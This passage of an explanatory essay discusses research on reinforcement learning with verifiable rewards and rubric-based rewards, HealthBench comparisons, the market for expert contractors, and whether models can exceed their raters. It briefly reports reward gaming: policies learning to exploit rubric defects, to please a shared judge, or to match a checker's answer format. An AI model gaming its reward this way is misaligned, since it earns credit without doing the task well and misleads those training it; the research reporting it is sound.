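Cai and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding help from a teacher. Ordinary training with verifiable rewards lowered success within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 points across five models. They then showed each model the teacher's worked solutions to a few problems near or beyond its limit, before more reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average success was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. At least some of that improvement may have come from the teacher's solutions rather than the reward.

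In these experiments, the researchers didn't know exactly what the base models had learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training very small models from scratch on artificial problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on these problems but didn't increase the share they could solve within 128 attempts.

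The result was different when they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve. The models then solved more of those problems and more with 15 to 20 operations, which they had almost always failed before. A solution counted only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed because some tested problems the base model already covered and others tested problems just beyond them.

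A model can learn to solve longer problems by choosing better among methods it already knows. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve artificial arithmetic problems with two to five steps by working either forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps then taught it to pick the better method for each problem, and it solved at least 95 per cent of new problems of that length. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 60 or 50 per cent. The researchers saw no new methods emerge.

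*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving individual steps can still create a new ability. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would probably fail 256 times in a row. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model will solve the problem 35 per cent of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one is partly a matter of definition.

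The February 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the dispute unresolved, but describes a consensus that the result depends on how close the task is to the base model's limit. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes evidence that models learn to combine skills, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

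Newer evidence hasn't settled the matter. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a one-billion-parameter model as it trained on school mathematics. First-attempt success rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and success within 256 attempts from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, a difference of only three problems out of 128. They also found no clear change in how well a simple classifier could detect arithmetic errors from the model's internal activations. Most of the models in this dispute are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, which may respond differently to much longer training.

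Yue and colleagues argue that the limit comes from the base model, while their critics argue that developers can raise it with suitable problems and enough training. Neither side attributes the limit to raters, who don't have to understand the solution in either case.

### Training from a rubric

Verifiable rewards need an answer that a program can check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) says this limits them to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. A medical question can have many good answers in different words. Rubrics break the judgement of an answer into smaller questions, such as whether it mentions a dangerous side effect. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), researchers have used expert rubrics to evaluate models and have more recently used rubrics in training.

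Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, at the data company Scale AI, describe a typical procedure:

1. A professional writes criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt and marks how important each one is. Alternatively, a model drafts them from a reference answer.
2. The policy writes several answers to the prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used 16.
3. Another language model, the judge, checks each answer against the criteria.
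4. The results become a score between 0 and 1.
5. GRPO uses that score as the reward, making the better answers more likely.

The simplest way to combine the results is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. If a user who takes a blood thinner asks about ibuprofen, a hypothetical rubric might treat a warning about bleeding as essential, a suggestion to ask a pharmacist as important, a plain explanation as optional and recommending a dose as the pitfall. The weights of these four criteria add up to 2.9.

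An answer that omits the warning but meets the other three criteria scores 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66. An answer that gives the warning and avoids recommending a dose, but does nothing else, also scores 0.66. Training would reward the two equally, although a doctor would probably prefer the one with the warning. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle. They got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10.

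When a professional compares two answers, they judge only those two, and a reward model has to generalise from the choice. If they write a rubric instead, a judge can use it to score any number of new answers to the same prompt, but a good point missing from the rubric earns no credit unless the judge goes beyond it.

### How rubrics compare with other rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested several kinds of training on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians had written rubrics. They trained on about 3,500 prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The table shows the overall scores.

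| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, while using rubrics based on reference answers raised it by 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method was significantly better than a judge with a reference answer, but the two scores differ by only 0.3 points.

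The test also favoured rubrics in two ways. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so a model trained on rubrics had already been trained for that kind of grading. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and the test, so a model that learned to produce answers this judge rated highly would score well whether or not a doctor agreed. In a separate experiment, rubrics improved results on multiple-choice science questions by up to 7 per cent over a plain judge's score. This is stronger evidence for the method because those questions have fixed answers.

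None of these methods used the pairwise human comparisons of ordinary RLHF. *RubricCraft* (2026) cites closer evidence from Viswanathan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that checklist feedback worked better than reward models for teaching models to follow instructions. Checklists suit this task because it is often easy to list what an instruction asks for, so the result may not hold for teaching models to write good poems.

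Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether a rubric helps a judge choose between an answer that a practitioner had approved and a deliberately altered version of it. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, and small judges improved most. But these choices may be easier than those raters face, because the researchers created the differences themselves.

*RubricCraft* warns that once a rubric becomes a reward, the policy will learn to exploit its defects. Revising the rubric during training may help. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the score on a difficult part of HealthBench rose from 8.83 to 13.02 with a rubric that changed as the policy improved. A model retrained from the beginning with the final version of that rubric scored only 9.04. The most useful criteria may therefore depend on the mistakes a model is making at the time.

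Developers can also combine rubrics with verifiable rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one project that used verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either alone.

### The market for experts

If people increasingly supply criteria and reference answers, developers have a reason to hire those who know the subject. OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT.

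Mercor, a San Francisco company, now recruits professionals for this work on a much larger scale. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the company has advertised for investment bankers, legal experts, astronomers and linguists, among others. Contractors use detailed rubrics to grade how well a model performs tasks such as drafting a legal brief.

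A Mercor spokesperson said the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80 per cent of them in the United States. The company says on its website that it pays an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. If both figures are right, Mercor pays for roughly 23,000 hours of work a day, or about 2,900 people working eight hours each. These figures don't show how much of the work involves rating answers.

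Less specialised work also continues. Angelo reports advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and describes a contractor with a background in news and marketing who transcribes and rates videos. Mercor's growth shows that expert work has become a large business, but it doesn't show that experts have replaced general raters.

The prices suggest that skill matters, since companies would have little reason to pay $150 an hour for work that anyone could do equally well. But prices don't measure how much better the resulting models are. A company might hire lawyers to write difficult tasks, test a finished model or reassure customers, and none of these would show that expert ratings improved training.

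In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, a model drafted rubrics from reference answers, which stood in for expert guidance. Removing the reference answers lowered the score by about 4 points, but rubrics that people wrote did no better than those the model drafted with them. Expert knowledge seems to have been useful in this test even when no expert wrote the criteria or judged the policy's answers.

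### Mathematics and the unqualified claim

The claim that a model can be no better than its raters is hardest to defend in mathematics. In 2026, Chen and colleagues used GRPO with verifiable rewards to train a model that was small by current standards. It then solved 77.5 per cent of MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, on the first attempt, and 39.6 per cent of OlympiadBench, a harder set. The researchers didn't test any raters, but an average person hired to compare chatbot answers would be very unlikely to match those scores. *Escaping the Verifier* describes some larger open models trained with verifiable rewards as performing at expert level.

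These results are evidence against a limit on the whole system, but they don't show that training on ratings can make a model better than its raters. Before GRPO, the same model already solved 64.5 per cent of MATH-500 and 28.5 per cent of OlympiadBench. Most of its success therefore came from earlier training, and the further improvement came from checking answers against a key. Chen and colleagues think some of the improvement from this kind of training comes from learning to present answers in the form the checker requires.

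It is harder to tell how much commercial systems depend on raters. If a developer combines pretraining, demonstrations, verifiable rewards and human comparisons, we can't infer from a high mathematics score what the comparisons contributed.

The claim that raters limit a model is more plausible for qualities that have no automatic check, such as good prose, sound advice and practical judgement. A program can count the words in a story or confirm that a legal memo contains certain headings, but it can't establish that the story is moving or that the memo recommends the right settlement. A rubric can require the memo to discuss the risk of losing in court, but someone still has to decide how much that risk should matter. If a model judge decides, its decision may reflect preferences learned from earlier raters or from its pretraining text.

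Later outcomes don't always provide a check either. A client who settles a case may never learn what a court would have awarded, and one who loses in court may still have received good advice.
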